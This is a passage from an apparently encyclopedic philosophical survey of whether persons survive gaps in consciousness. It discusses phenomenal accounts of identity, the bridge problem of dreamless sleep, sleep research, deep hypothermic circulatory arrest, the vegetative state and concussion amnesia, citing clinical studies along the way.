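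Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, tries to support this approach without relying on intuitions about imagined cases. When you think "2 + 2 = 4", you can be certain that the thought is yours. The thought takes at least a few milliseconds, so you can also be certain that you existed throughout it. The same is true of each successive few milliseconds of normal experience, so by the transitivity of identity, the person at the start of an unbroken stream of experience is the person at its end. Unbroken experience is therefore sufficient for persistence.

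Duncan then argues that if a stream of experience can continue without something, that thing is not necessary for persistence. Suppose that, while you are thinking "2 + 2 = 4", aliens painlessly destroy all of your body except your cerebrum, which they keep working normally. You finish the thought without noticing. Duncan concludes that you have survived, and since a cerebrum is not an animal, animalism must be false. If a neuroscientist erased all your memories in the middle of the thought, you would survive that too, so memory is not necessary either.

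Duncan argues that a theory produces contradictions if it lets a person persist either through experience or through something else, such as the life of the body, because one person could meet the first condition and another the second. Suppose having either the same brain or the same right arm were enough, and a surgeon gave Peter's right arm to Quinton. Peter would then be identical both with Quinton and with the man who still has Peter's brain.

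The step about certainty is open to doubt. At the end of the thought, you can be certain that you are thinking it. But the claim that you were also there when it began is about the past, though only the very recent past, and if someone else had begun the thought, it would presumably seem the same to you. Duncan replies that there is no difference between thinking "2 + 2 = 4" and seeming to think it. That is plausible as a claim about what the thought is like, but less so as a claim about how many thinkers it had. An animalist could say that an animal began the thought and a cerebrum finished it. That is an uncomfortable position, so the argument counts against animalism without refuting it.

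### A capacity that lasts through the night

The bridge problem is how to explain how a person survives a period without experience if personal identity depends on experience. It arises because three claims conflict: a person lasts only as long as an unbroken stream of experience, dreamless sleep breaks the stream, and the person who wakes up is the one who fell asleep. According to the publisher's summary of Dainton (2008), *The Phenomenal Self*, losses of consciousness are the most pressing problem for any experience-based approach.

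Dainton gives up the first claim. He holds that a subject of experience is a being that *can* have experiences, whether or not it is having any. Something has a capacity for consciousness if it will produce consciousness when triggered. Philosophers call this a first-order capacity, to distinguish it from the ability to acquire one. Two capacities belong to the same subject if they could contribute to a single stream of consciousness. A sleeping woman has the capacity to hear an alarm and the capacity to feel cramp in her leg, and if both woke her, she would experience the noise and the pain together. Dainton calls such experiences co-conscious. Her capacities at successive moments also belong together, because if they had been active, each moment's experience would have run into the next.

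*From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves* (Dainton, 2015) defends the stronger claim that subjects are nothing more than such capacities. Dainton compares the potential for experience to the electrical potential in a railway's power rail. The electrical potential can be continuous between two places whether the rail is one long piece or several shorter ones laid end to end. The comparison suits sleep because a rail stays live when no train is drawing current.

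Under Duncan's definition, a person has the capacity for consciousness at a given time if her parts, and the relations between them, are such that she is conscious or would be if someone stimulated her appropriately. Appropriate stimulation can't add or remove any of the parts directly responsible for her consciousness, or rearrange them beyond the small changes that any stimulation causes. Alarm clocks, cold water and vigorous shaking count, but a frontal lobe transplant doesn't if the frontal lobe is one of those parts.

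He also suggests a test for whether a person's capacity for consciousness stays the same from one moment to the next. If we take away everything that differs between the two moments, and what remains could still be conscious given the right stimulation, then the capacity is the same. A sleeper passes easily, because hardly anything in her brain changes between three o'clock in the morning and a moment later. A chain of such moments connects bedtime with breakfast, and could connect an adult with the child she was at eight, since each link allows for small replacements. On this view, dreamless sleep leaves no gap in the capacity, because an alarm would have woken her at any point in the night.

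The review of Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises the difficulty that many people are capable of the same range of experiences, so the range can't determine who is who after a gap in experience. Two people asleep in the same room, for example, could share the same range. Dainton also requires that the capacities could contribute to the same stream of consciousness. But if a sleeper has no experiences at either of two moments, something else has to make it true that experiences at those moments would have been joined. The obvious candidate is the working brain present at both moments, which is roughly what Duncan proposes. But the more the explanation depends on the brain, the less it differs from McMahan's embodied mind account.

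A more radical objection is that an unused capacity may not be enough for survival. Suppose that aliens anaesthetise you and a famous politician. They destroy your body and all of your brain except the tissue that produces consciousness, then replace the corresponding tissue in the politician's brain with yours. According to Dainton and Duncan, you are the person who wakes up with the politician's face and voice and remembers winning an election.

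Many people will doubt this. They would probably doubt it less if you had been conscious throughout, so that a single stream of experience ran from your old life into the politician's memories. The philosopher Peter Unger noticed in 1990 that we are generally more willing to believe that someone survives a drastic change if experience continues through it. But it would be surprising if an anaesthetic made the difference between life and death, so you survive either both versions of the operation or neither.

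Defenders of the phenomenal account can start from the conscious version, where survival seems hard to deny, and conclude that you also survive the unconscious one. Critics can start from the unconscious version and conclude that the continuing experience misled us in the conscious one. Unger sided with the critics on this point, and thought we should trust our judgements about cases without consciousness. It is hard to find a neutral reason for starting from either version.

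Ordinary sleepers keep their bodies, memories and brains as well as their capacity for experience, so the case doesn't suggest that they die. But it makes it less clear that they survive because of that capacity.

### Joining the evening to the morning

In *Phenomenal Continuity and the Bridge Problem* (2011), Johan Gustafsson accepts that experience must continue for a person to persist, but denies that dreamless sleep interrupts it. He argues that the last experience before sleep and the first one afterwards can be co-conscious in Dainton's sense, following each other directly as if no time had passed. Two scenes in a film can be continuous in a similar way, even if the crew shot them on different days.

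Gustafsson's evidence is a very small number of introspective reports, and other people might well report the opposite. Introspection probably couldn't settle the question anyway. A man who wakes with the impression that his experience has just begun afresh may have been dreaming a moment earlier and forgotten it. The last part of the dream could even linger in his first waking experience too faintly for him to notice. So the proposal is hard to rule out, but there is little reason to believe it.

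It would also need to be true very often, because sleepers pass in and out of dreams and a single night may contain several gaps, each needing its own join. If one join failed, the next experience the brain produced would belong to a new person, although the body, the brain and all the memories were the same, which is very hard to believe. Even someone who thinks our experiences always join up can ask whether we would cease to exist if they didn't.

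### Selves that end

Galen Strawson accepts that the subject of experience does not last the night. In Strawson (2009), *Metaphysics*, a part of his book *Selves*, he distinguishes three meanings of "subject of experience": the whole human being, a lasting inner self that has experiences, and a "thin subject", which exists only while there is experience for it to have. Strawson, a materialist, thinks a thin subject consists entirely of brain activity. If, as he assumes, experience has gaps, no thin subject can last as long as a human being.

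Strawson denies that the brain's survival overnight makes the evening's subject and the morning's a single self. Thomas Nagel explains why in "The I in Me", his review of *Selves* in the London Review of Books. At any one moment, a self is a single thing because its experiences are unified, with the music, the taste of the wine and the worry about the car keys all present to one subject. Strawson holds that only the same kind of unity could make it a single thing over time, and the brain's physical survival does not provide it. By this standard, selves also end while we are awake, as our experience changes. Strawson thinks a self lasts no longer than the lived present, which is less than a second.

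Strawson says that this is how life feels to him. When he remembers an embarrassing episode, he takes for granted that it happened to the human being he is, but he has no sense that his present inner self was there. Nagel finds this hard to imagine, and thinks it would be natural to describe Strawson as denying that there is any self apart from the human being. *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness* disputes Strawson's related claim that waking thought is full of moments of complete unconsciousness, and argues that he misdescribes what he observes.

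Strawson admits that his conclusion conflicts with ordinary thought, but does not regard that as an objection. A better objection is to his premise about unity. His argument works only if nothing but experience can link a subject's experiences across a gap, and Dainton and Duncan hold that a capacity can also do this. Stokes (2014), in *Crossing the bridge*, questions whether the self we are aware of from the inside must be the same object that a theory of identity is about, which he thinks both Dainton and Strawson assume. If Stokes is right, Strawson's account of how his inner life feels could be correct without showing how long he lasts.

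Strawson's view does not make sleep especially dangerous. He accepts that the human being persists through the night, with its knowledge of French and its political opinions. He thinks that selves are short-lived and end constantly during the day too, so on his view falling asleep is no worse for them than staying awake.

### Whether experience stops

The bridge problem would not arise for sleep if experience never stopped. Descartes believed it never does. According to Strawson, he thought that a mind is its conscious thinking, so that a mind without thoughts is as impossible as a body without size. Leibniz supposed that we always have tiny perceptions we don't notice. Locke objected that "every drowsy nod" counts against those who say the soul is always thinking.

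Since the 1950s, researchers have investigated the question by waking people up. They divide sleep into REM sleep, in which the eyes move rapidly and the brain's electrical activity resembles that of waking life, and non-REM sleep, which runs from the light stage N1 through N2 to the slow-wave sleep of N3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) cites figures from 2000 in which people reported dreams after 81.9% of awakenings from REM sleep and 43% from non-REM sleep. Many researchers had long thought that dreams occurred only in REM sleep and that deep sleep was blank.

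In *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (2016), the philosopher Jennifer Windt and her co-authors Nielsen and Thompson argue that even sleep without dreams can involve experience. They define dreaming as the experience of being present in a hallucinated world, so a sleeper who has an isolated image, thinks about something or feels a pain in one leg is conscious without dreaming. They also consider whether a sleeper could be aware without any images or thoughts, as some experienced meditators say they are.

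People woken from N2 and N3 sleep report dreams, no dreams and "white dreams" about equally often. A white dream is the impression of having dreamt without any memory of the dream's content. Windt and colleagues suggest that some of these reports describe experiences with very little content rather than richer dreams since forgotten. They also describe a patient who suddenly stood up in bed during N3, the deepest stage, and raised his arm. He later said he had been trying to hold up a collapsing roof. By their definition that was a dream, but it shows that even very deep sleep can contain vivid experience.

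The largest body of recent evidence comes from Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*. They woke 44 healthy young adults a total of 1,024 times from N2 sleep, which makes up about half of a normal night. The sleepers remembered an experience after 432 awakenings (42%), reported a white dream after 364 (36%), and reported nothing after 228 (22%).

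The researchers then asked the people who had reported nothing whether they had been completely unconscious or had had a bare sense of being present or of time passing. About half gave each answer, so only around one awakening in nine led to a report of complete unconsciousness.

The second question may have produced some of these answers, since a drowsy person who remembers nothing may pick either option to be helpful. But the two groups of reports also differed in other ways. When participants reported a bare sense of presence, they rated their sleep as shallower than for any other kind of report. When they reported complete unconsciousness, they rated it about as deep as when they reported a dream, and they felt sleepier than for any other kind of report. This suggests that the answers reflect a real difference, though the same half-awake people gave both the answers and the ratings. Michalak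 and colleagues did not wake anyone from N3, so their figures do not cover the whole night.

### Why a blank report may mislead

A person can report an experience only if the brain stored some trace of it and the trace survived waking up. If either step fails, the sleeper will say there was nothing, as would someone who really had been unconscious. White dreams, in which people are sure they experienced something but cannot say what, show how easily this can happen. People reported them in more than a third of the awakenings from N2 sleep. If the impression of having dreamt had also faded, the researchers would have counted these people as reporting no experience.

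People may also report dreams that they did not have while asleep. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in the 1970s that a dream might be a false memory that the brain produces at the moment of waking. There is now good evidence that at least some dreams do occur during sleep, because lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can signal to researchers during REM sleep by moving their eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand. Sleepers have no comparable way to signal that they are experiencing nothing.

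Indian philosophers argued about a version of this problem many centuries ago, asking how someone who wakes up and says "I slept well and knew nothing" could know that. Followers of Advaita Vedānta said that she remembers it. They identified the self with consciousness, so they held that she must have been conscious all night, though not of any object, because she would have ceased to exist if consciousness had stopped. The Nyāya school held that consciousness is a quality the self sometimes has and sometimes lacks, so the self could last through an unconscious night. On their account, she infers that she knew nothing from how she feels and from having no memories of the night.

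The Advaitins objected that the inference is circular. To conclude that she knew nothing because her mind was inactive, she would first need to know that it was inactive. She could infer this from feeling refreshed only if she had already learnt that this feeling follows an inactive mind, but she has never observed her own mind while it was inactive. Evan Thompson, one of Windt's co-authors, revived this debate in *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness* (2015). He concludes only that we could in principle remember a dreamless sleep that we experienced, not that consciousness lasts all night.

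Brain recordings don't entirely remove the circularity, because researchers learn which patterns of activity go with unconsciousness by waking people up and asking them. A pattern that regularly goes with blank reports could be a sign of unconsciousness or of failing to form memories. People may have had experiences they forgot, but that possibility is no reason to conclude that experience never stops. Windt and colleagues leave it open whether sleep includes periods of real unconsciousness.

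If personal identity requires an unbroken stream of consciousness, even frequent experience during sleep would not be enough to preserve it. A dream at two o'clock and a thought at four are not part of one stream unless something connects them. The awakening studies sample single moments, so they can't show that experience was continuous between them.

### The sleeper on other accounts

Dreamless sleep is less of a problem for most other accounts of personal identity. An animalist has nothing to explain, since the same organism breathes, digests and keeps warm all night and then wakes up. On the embodied mind account the sleeper also survives, because the same brain remains able to support consciousness.

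Defenders of the psychological account can point out that most of a person's psychology does not consist of experiences. A woman who speaks Portuguese still knows the language while she sleeps, and she still intends to catch the early train. These states last through the night, and she acts on them the next day. Modern versions of the account also avoid Locke's result about Socrates, because they don't require a person to remember everything she thought or felt. Locke's own rule implies that if she completely forgets a dream, a different person had it. Modern versions count the dream as hers because many other psychological links connect the dreamer with the woman who wakes up.

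Someone who believes in souls can say that the soul lasts through the night, either thinking all the time, as Descartes held, or resting. Locke objected that having the same soul is not enough to be the same person. He imagined two men who take turns to sleep and share one soul, which thinks in whichever of them is awake. He argued that if neither man remembers what the soul thought in the other, they are two persons. A believer in souls can reply that they are one person with two sets of memories, but then it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether the soul that wakes up in a body is the one that fell asleep there. Four-dimensionalists can count the hours of sleep among a person's temporal parts, provided the relation they use to join the parts also holds during the night.

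Some people worry that they die every night and that someone else wakes up with their memories. Waking up does not prove them wrong, since a newcomer with the same memories would be just as sure of having been there the day before. Duncan jokes that he took a nap and survived, and admits he can add little except that nearly everyone finds it obvious that we survive sleep, and that our ideas about responsibility and the future depend on it.

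Nobody can refute the worry, but that is no evidence for it. Nobody could refute the idea that a new person replaces us every second while we are awake, either. An argument for the worry would need to show that experience stops during dreamless sleep, that we exist only while we are having experiences, and that nothing can exist again after a gap. Sleep research supports only the first claim, and not conclusively.

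## General anaesthesia and reversible coma

An alarm clock can wake a sleeper but not a patient under general anaesthesia, and a badly injured or very cold brain may be temporarily unable to produce any experience. If people survive such periods, a theory that ties survival to the capacity for experience has to explain how.

### How anaesthesia differs from sleep

In general anaesthesia, drugs keep the brain unconscious for as long as the anaesthetist gives them, whereas a sleeping brain moves through its stages by itself. A loud enough noise will wake a sleeper, but an anaesthetised patient normally doesn't wake even when the surgeon cuts into her. Her condition is closer to a coma than to sleep, though it ends when the drugs wear off. The two states also look different on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Deep anaesthesia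 can produce bursts of activity with flat stretches between them, a pattern not seen in healthy adults' sleep.

On Duncan's version of the phenomenal account, the two conditions are still alike in the way that matters. Clearing a drug from the brain seems to count as appropriate stimulation, because the drug was never one of the parts that produce consciousness. This stretches the word "stimulation", since removing an obstacle is not much like ringing a bell, but it gives the answer nearly everyone wants, which is that the anaesthetised patient keeps her capacity for consciousness and so survives the operation.

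### Surgery without a circulation

Surgeons replacing the aortic arch, the part of the body's main artery that feeds the vessels to the head, may have to stop the patient's blood flow completely. At normal body temperature this would quickly injure the brain, so they cool the patient first. This technique is called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest.

*Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ziganshin and Elefteriades, 2013) describes how surgeons at Yale perform this procedure. A heart-lung machine cools the patient to 18 or 19 °C over 30 to 40 minutes, while ice surrounds the head. At 18 °C the body's metabolism runs at 12% to 25% of its usual rate, so the brain needs far less oxygen. The surgeons then stop the circulation and work on the empty artery. In a series of 394 patients, the arrest lasted 31 minutes on average and ranged from 10 to 66 minutes. Rewarming takes about an hour.

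McDevitt, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, reviewed 40 studies covering 3,287 patients. As the patient cools, the EEG waves become smaller and break up into bursts, the gaps between the bursts lengthen, and eventually the recording is flat. The same stages occur in reverse during rewarming. Researchers often count an EEG as silent when it stays below two millionths of a volt for two or three minutes.

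The temperature at which the brain becomes electrically silent varies considerably between patients. *Recommendations for Haemodynamic and Neurological Monitoring* gives a usual range of 15 to 18 °C. According to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, between 75% and 88% of patients still have electrical brain activity at 20 °C. Some patients' brains may therefore still be electrically active when blood flow stops. A flat recording is also limited evidence, because scalp electrodes pick up only the combined activity of many cells in the cortex.

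Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, looked for signs of experience during the arrest. They recruited 36 patients and, in most cases, used a tablet to show images and play the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones while the circulation was stopped. None of the 35 patients interviewed afterwards remembered the images or the words. Three named the right fruits when asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, which the researchers treat as possible unconscious learning. But many people would name these fruits anyway, and there was no comparison group. Three patients had other memories, including a conversation with God and a nurse's failed attempts to draw blood, but there is no evidence that these date from the arrest.

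Only nine of the EEG recordings were usable. Six were flat during the arrest, and three showed delta waves, the slow waves typical of deep sleep. Ross and colleagues suggest that some level of consciousness may be present, but the evidence is weak. Delta waves are compatible with unconsciousness, and in these three patients they appeared only while blood flow had stopped, in recordings that were flat immediately before and after. Electrical interference seems at least as likely an explanation.

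### Memory and thought afterwards

Ziganshin and Elefteriades describe a 78-year-old woman who spelled Elefteriades's twelve-letter surname forwards and then backwards the morning after her operation. Larger studies also suggest that most patients recover with their minds largely intact, though these studies do find some damage.

Percy, Widman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, sent questionnaires to people in mentally demanding jobs, reasoning that they would notice even a slight decline. The 29 who replied had undergone 17 to 54 minutes of circulatory arrest. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", their answers averaged 3.01, and those of the relatives or friends who also answered, usually spouses, averaged 3.00. Patients who had undergone aortic surgery without arrest gave almost the same answers. But 16 of the 45 people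 contacted did not reply, and a questionnaire can miss a decline that a test would detect.

Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, tested 170 patients four weeks after surgery. About 40% had declined substantially in at least one of five areas of cognition, regardless of how deeply the surgeons had cooled them. But circulatory arrest may not be the main cause. In the comparison summarised in CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, 11 of 29 patients who had undergone arrest showed a deficit, as did 13 of 33 who had aortic surgery without it. Some of the deficits involved memory. Heart surgery in general seems to carry this risk. However, in a subset of 43 patients with brain scans, Hughes and colleagues also found that longer arrests were associated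 with a greater loss of connectivity in the right frontal lobe.

Some patients also have more serious injuries. In the studies that McDevitt and colleagues reviewed, between 0% and 21% of patients had neurological problems after surgery, ranging from confusion to paralysis. In the Yale series, 3.1% of patients who had surgery on the ascending aorta or arch had a stroke. Partly because of these risks, many surgeons now operate at warmer temperatures and keep some blood flowing to the brain.

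These studies measured how well patients could think and remember, but not whether they still knew their own past. If they didn't, a spouse would almost certainly have noticed. The memories that return must therefore depend on something that lasts when the brain's electrical activity stops, presumably the connections between neurons.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that a person is an unbroken process in the brain. Wiley (2019), who advocates copying minds into computers, argues in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* that such a view must set a minimum level of activity below which the original person is lost. A doctor who read on a chart that a patient had become too cold could then conclude that the revived patient was only a copy. Wiley points out that nobody treats revived patients like this. That shows what people believe, and a defender of the view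 could answer that they are mistaken. But the defender would then have to explain why the activity matters so much when the memories, the character and the brain all remain without it.

### Whether the cold brain keeps its capacity

The phenomenal account requires only a continuous capacity for consciousness, not continuous activity. Whether a patient at 18 °C has this capacity depends on how much intervention counts as stimulation. Duncan includes cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which restores blood flow without rearranging the brain. Restarting a heart-lung machine and warming the patient is more elaborate, but if this also leaves the relevant parts of the brain in place, she has kept her capacity and survives.

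Brain injury is a harder case for Duncan. Some comas are caused by drugs and leave the capacity for consciousness intact. Others probably involve structural damage to the tissue that produces consciousness, so no stimulation could wake the patient until the tissue healed. Duncan considers a woman called Aurora, who loses this capacity after a brain injury and whose brain later repairs itself. On his view, the woman who wakes up is not Aurora. He accepts this because he holds that nobody can come back into existence after ceasing to exist.

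When a woman wakes from a coma, her family's confidence that she is their daughter doesn't depend on which part of her brain had stopped working. This would be true even if no real coma were like Aurora's, as a defender of Duncan could hope. Nobody knows exactly which structures produce consciousness, so perhaps everyone who has recovered had an intact capacity for it all along.

### Four operations on the tonsils

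Four imagined operations make the problem more precise. In each, a surgeon is removing your tonsils under anaesthetic when something goes wrong in the part of your brain that produces consciousness. Someone wakes up at the expected time with a brain made of exactly the same matter as yours, in the same arrangement.

Suppose first that the surgeon gives you the wrong drug, which slightly alters the structure of that part of the brain. Your brain now couldn't produce consciousness even without the anaesthetic, but it responds by releasing a chemical that completely reverses the change. If survival requires an intact capacity for consciousness at every moment, as Duncan thinks, the surgeon has killed you and a new person wakes up in your place. Dainton and Bayne called this kind of verdict "highly implausible", and it is hard to disagree.

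Dainton and Bayne's remedy was to appeal to a second-order capacity for consciousness, which something has if it cannot produce consciousness now but will regain the ability if left alone in normal conditions. Your self-repairing brain has this capacity throughout, so you survive, and so does Aurora.

Now suppose that your brain cannot reverse the damage, but the surgeon notices his mistake and quickly injects a chemical that does. Your brain would never have recovered on its own, so you had lost the second-order capacity as well. This version of the account implies that you died, but that you would have lived if your own brain had released the chemical. It is very hard to see why the source of the chemical should matter so much. Deep hypothermia raises a similar problem in real patients. If cooling removes the first-order capacity, it also removes the second-order one, since a patient left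 to herself at 18 °C with no circulation would die. To say that she survives, Dainton and Bayne would have to count the surgical team as part of her normal conditions.

Dainton later considered a less strict version, on which a defective capacity is enough. A brain has a defective capacity if it can't currently produce consciousness but could after fairly minor alterations, whoever makes them. This covers both the brain that repairs itself and the one that needs the surgeon's antidote.

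In the next operation, the surgeon aims a laser at the wrong place and damages your brain so badly that it is only slightly closer to being able to produce consciousness than your liver is. A machine that scanned your brain beforehand then puts every atom back where it was. These repairs are not minor alterations, so even the generous version of Dainton's view implies that you have ceased to exist. Intuitions are less firm here than about the antidote, but many people would still expect to wake up.

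Dainton could respond by allowing more serious defects. But there is no obvious place to stop, and the more damage he allows, the less the remaining capacity seems able to keep anyone in existence. In the earlier example, aliens moved the tissue that produces your consciousness into a politician's head. If Dainton allowed enough damage, they could first wreck much of that tissue and repair it with neurons from the politician's brain, and you would still be the one who woke up remembering the election. But while the tissue was damaged, no stream of experience could have run from your old life into his, so the original reason for thinking that you went with the tissue no longer applies. The account therefore has to allow more damage in comas than in transplants.

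In the last operation, the surgeon becomes convinced that a demon is living in your brain. He removes the entire part that produces consciousness and dissolves it in a tank of acid, and the machine then rebuilds it from the same particles. While the tissue is dissolved, nothing remains that could be called a capacity, even a defective one, so you do not survive on any version of the account that requires a continuous capacity.

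Someone who thinks you survive the acid could say that you exist whenever the same matter is producing consciousness. But this view also implies that nobody lives to be old, since most of the matter in the brain is replaced over time, as the protein measurements suggest. Allowing gradual replacement would avoid this problem, but someone might then collect your discarded matter and build another brain from it, which raises a version of the problem of Hobbes's second ship.

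### A ship in pieces

If a shipwright takes a ship apart in autumn, stores the planks in a yard and puts them back in place in spring, most people would call it the same ship. They would probably be less sure whether it existed during the winter. The owner might say the ship was in the yard, in pieces. Hobbes thought it stopped existing and then existed again, but White thought this was impossible.

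Locke agreed with White about ordinary things, at least in principle, writing that one thing cannot have "two beginnings of existence". But applying this to the ship assumes that its return in spring is a second beginning, and someone who believes in gaps in existence will call it a resumption, like play after lunch in the cricket match. The principle therefore doesn't show that gaps are impossible, though their defenders must still explain what connects the ship in spring to the one in autumn if there was no ship in between.

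There is a fairly good answer for the ship. Its planks spent the winter intact, with the shapes and nail holes that fit them together, so much of the ship's structure was still there in the yard. A slightly damaged brain also keeps much of its structure, and a cold one keeps even more, because hardly anything in it has moved. Duncan allows that anyone who believes in gaps could amend his theory to let a causal link or shared parts connect a person's capacities before and after an interruption, in which case Aurora would be the woman who wakes up.

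The acid leaves only particles, with no larger parts comparable to the ship's planks, and their arrangement survives only in the machine's record. If the record preserves you, the machine could have used new particles, as the teletransporter does. If you need the same particles to survive, ordinary metabolism is a threat because it replaces them. Requiring both avoids these results, but it applies different rules to living and rebuilt brains, and it is hard to see a reason for this except the wish to get the right answers. So the dismantled ship gives much more support to survival in a coma than to survival in the tank.

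### The same patients on other accounts

The four operations are easy cases for animalists as long as the body stays alive. The same organism is on the table throughout, and it recovers from damage to the tissue that produces consciousness as it would from any other injury. Circulatory arrest is harder, because the patient has no heartbeat, breathing or blood flow. *Does Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest for Aortic Surgery Trigger Near-Death Experience?* describes the condition as "reversible clinical death". An animalist can reply that the patient's cells are still using energy, though slowly, and that her life has slowed but not ended.

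On the psychological account, patients survive both anaesthesia and arrest, since the structure of the brain preserves their memories and intentions, which become available again afterwards. The account also applies easily to the self-repairing brain and the antidote. In the laser and acid cases, whether the patient survives depends on where the memories were stored. If the surgeon destroyed only the tissue that produces consciousness, the memories may have survived elsewhere. If he destroyed the memories too, they came back through the machine, and psychological theorists will disagree about whether that is the right kind of cause, as they do about the teletransporter.

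The embodied mind account allows survival in more cases than Duncan's because a person stops existing only when they permanently lose the capacity for consciousness. Aurora therefore survives. But the word "permanently" seems to make a patient's existence on Monday depend on whether a surgeon finds the antidote on Tuesday. McMahan's supporters could say that existence depends on whether the brain is beyond repair, but that changes with what surgeons can repair. Survival in the acid looks unlikely in any case, since nothing of the relevant part of the brain remains for the later one to continue.

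Four-dimensionalists can accept that a person has a gap between two temporal parts, if the relation that joins the parts can hold across the gap. People who believe in souls can say the same about anaesthesia and coma as they say about sleep.

### The vegetative state

A patient in a vegetative state sleeps and wakes, and her eyes open and move, but she shows no sign of awareness. When the condition is permanent, the accounts differ on whether she still exists. On animalism she does, because the organism is alive. If she has permanently lost the capacity for consciousness, she has ceased to exist on the phenomenal and embodied mind accounts, and also on the psychological account, since none of her memories or intentions remain.

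Relatives can be drawn to both answers. They may visit her every week and also say that they lost her years ago. The animalist can object that if she has ceased to exist, the living organism in the bed was never her, even though it sat wherever she sat and had the same brain. The other side can reply that if she had been told she would end up like this, she might reasonably have thought it no better than death. Both points have force, and they are compatible, because she may still exist but have lost everything that made existing worthwhile to her.

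In *Persistence Without Personhood*, Gottlieb (2021) separates survival from what matters in a different way. He assumes that we are essentially subjects of experience, so we cannot survive the complete loss of consciousness. But he argues that being a person also requires access to one's experiences, meaning the ability to use them in thinking, remembering and acting. By a person, he means someone who can be responsible for her actions and has reason to care about her future. He imagines a man called John whose stream of experience continues into an afterlife where he has no beliefs, desires or memories and can't form any. John can taste the wine there but cannot notice that he is tasting it. Gottlieb thinks this is still John, but that before his death John has no reason to care what happens to him in that afterlife.

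The obvious objection is that John might be in pain. Gottlieb replies that a pain may hurt only because the person wants it to stop, and John no longer wants anything. This reply relies on a disputed theory of pain. Most people would probably still be afraid, as they are when they imagine Williams's captor promising to erase their memories before torturing them.

Gottlieb applies this to a 23-year-old woman whom Adrian Owen and colleagues studied in 2006. She met the clinical criteria for a vegetative state, but when they asked her to imagine certain activities, her brain scans showed the same patterns as those of healthy volunteers. Owen's team concluded that she was conscious, though others dispute this. Gottlieb says that even if she was conscious, she had lost what matters unless she could also access her experiences. But she seems to have had that access, because to carry out the task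 she had to understand the request, keep it in mind and act on it. This is the kind of access that John lacks. If the scans show that she was conscious, they are also good evidence that she was still a person in Gottlieb's sense, with reason to care about what happened to her next.

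## Concussion and the hours that leave no memory

A concussed footballer may run, shout and argue with the referee for half an hour, and remember none of it the next day. Unlike an anaesthetised patient, who has no experiences to remember, he may have been conscious throughout. This gap in his memory is a problem for any theory on which memory connects a person's present with their past.

### How doctors define concussion

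*Consensus statement on concussion in sport* (Patricios, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines a sport-related concussion as a brain injury from a blow to the head, neck or body that sends a force through the brain. The blow disturbs the brain's chemistry and may damage nerve fibres, but standard scans look normal. Symptoms can appear immediately or develop over hours, and they usually clear within days. The player may or may not lose consciousness. This definition fell just short of formal agreement, because 78.6% of the expert panel accepted it and the organisers required 80%.

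Silverberg, Iverson and colleagues (2023) offer a more practical test in *American Congress of Rehabilitation Medicine Diagnostic Criteria for Mild Traumatic Brain Injury*. After a plausible blow, one clinical sign is enough for a diagnosis, such as loss of consciousness, visible confusion or amnesia for what happened just afterwards. The injury no longer counts as mild if the patient is unconscious for more than 30 minutes or if the amnesia covers more than 24 hours. Of the 32 experts, 30 agreed that doctors may call a mild injury a concussion when a scan is normal or unnecessary. When researchers applied 17 earlier definitions to the same 11,907 children from emergency departments, the share classed as having a mild brain injury ranged from 7% to 99%.

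Doctors may stop calling brain injuries "mild". Hospitals have long sorted brain injuries into mild, moderate and severe by the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives a total score of 3 to 15 for a patient's eye opening, speech and movement. Manley, Dams-O’Connor and colleagues (2025), in *A new characterisation of acute traumatic brain injury*, proposed keeping the score but adding blood tests, scans and facts about the patient, such as age and medical history. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2025) announced that US trauma centres would begin testing the scheme. Pisică, Mikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The CBI-M framework for characterization of traumatic brain injury*, tried it on data from about 7,000 patients and found that it was closely associated with death and poor recovery at six months, though they think it needs further validation.

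One recommendation behind the new scheme is that doctors whose patient scores 14 or 15 also record whether she lost consciousness and how long any amnesia lasted (Menon, Silverberg and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Assessment on Days 1–14 for the Characterization of Traumatic Brain Injury*). A patient can be alert enough for a near-perfect score while forming no lasting memories.

Most people with a concussion stay conscious. *Epidemiology of sports-related concussion in seven US high school and collegiate sports* covers 375 injuries, and players lost consciousness in only 9% of them, typically for about five seconds. The figure was 23.3% among the 473 adults in *The Toronto Concussion Study*, who had all sought treatment, and 41.2% among the 86 athletes at a German trauma centre in *Sports-Related Concussion Is a Personalized Issue* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2022). The rates probably differ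 because people who black out are more likely to end up in hospital and be counted there.

### Lost time before and after the blow

Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before an injury. Post-traumatic amnesia is the period after a head injury when the patient may be awake but forms no lasting memories. She may also be confused or agitated. *Management and Prognosis of Patients with Mild Traumatic Brain Injury* describes several tests for tracking it, including the Galveston Orientation and Amnesia Test, on which a score of at least 75 out of 100 over two days marks the end of the amnesia.

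In the American sports data, 30% of the injuries caused some amnesia. Post-traumatic amnesia lasted a median of 20 minutes, and 90% of cases ended within three hours. Retrograde amnesia persisted for a median of 30 minutes, but the period forgotten is usually just the seconds or minutes before a mild injury.

Silverberg and colleagues hold that retrograde amnesia rarely occurs alone, and that when it does, the cause may be something other than a brain injury, such as fainting. The sports data fit this poorly, since 30 of the 112 players with amnesia had only the retrograde kind.

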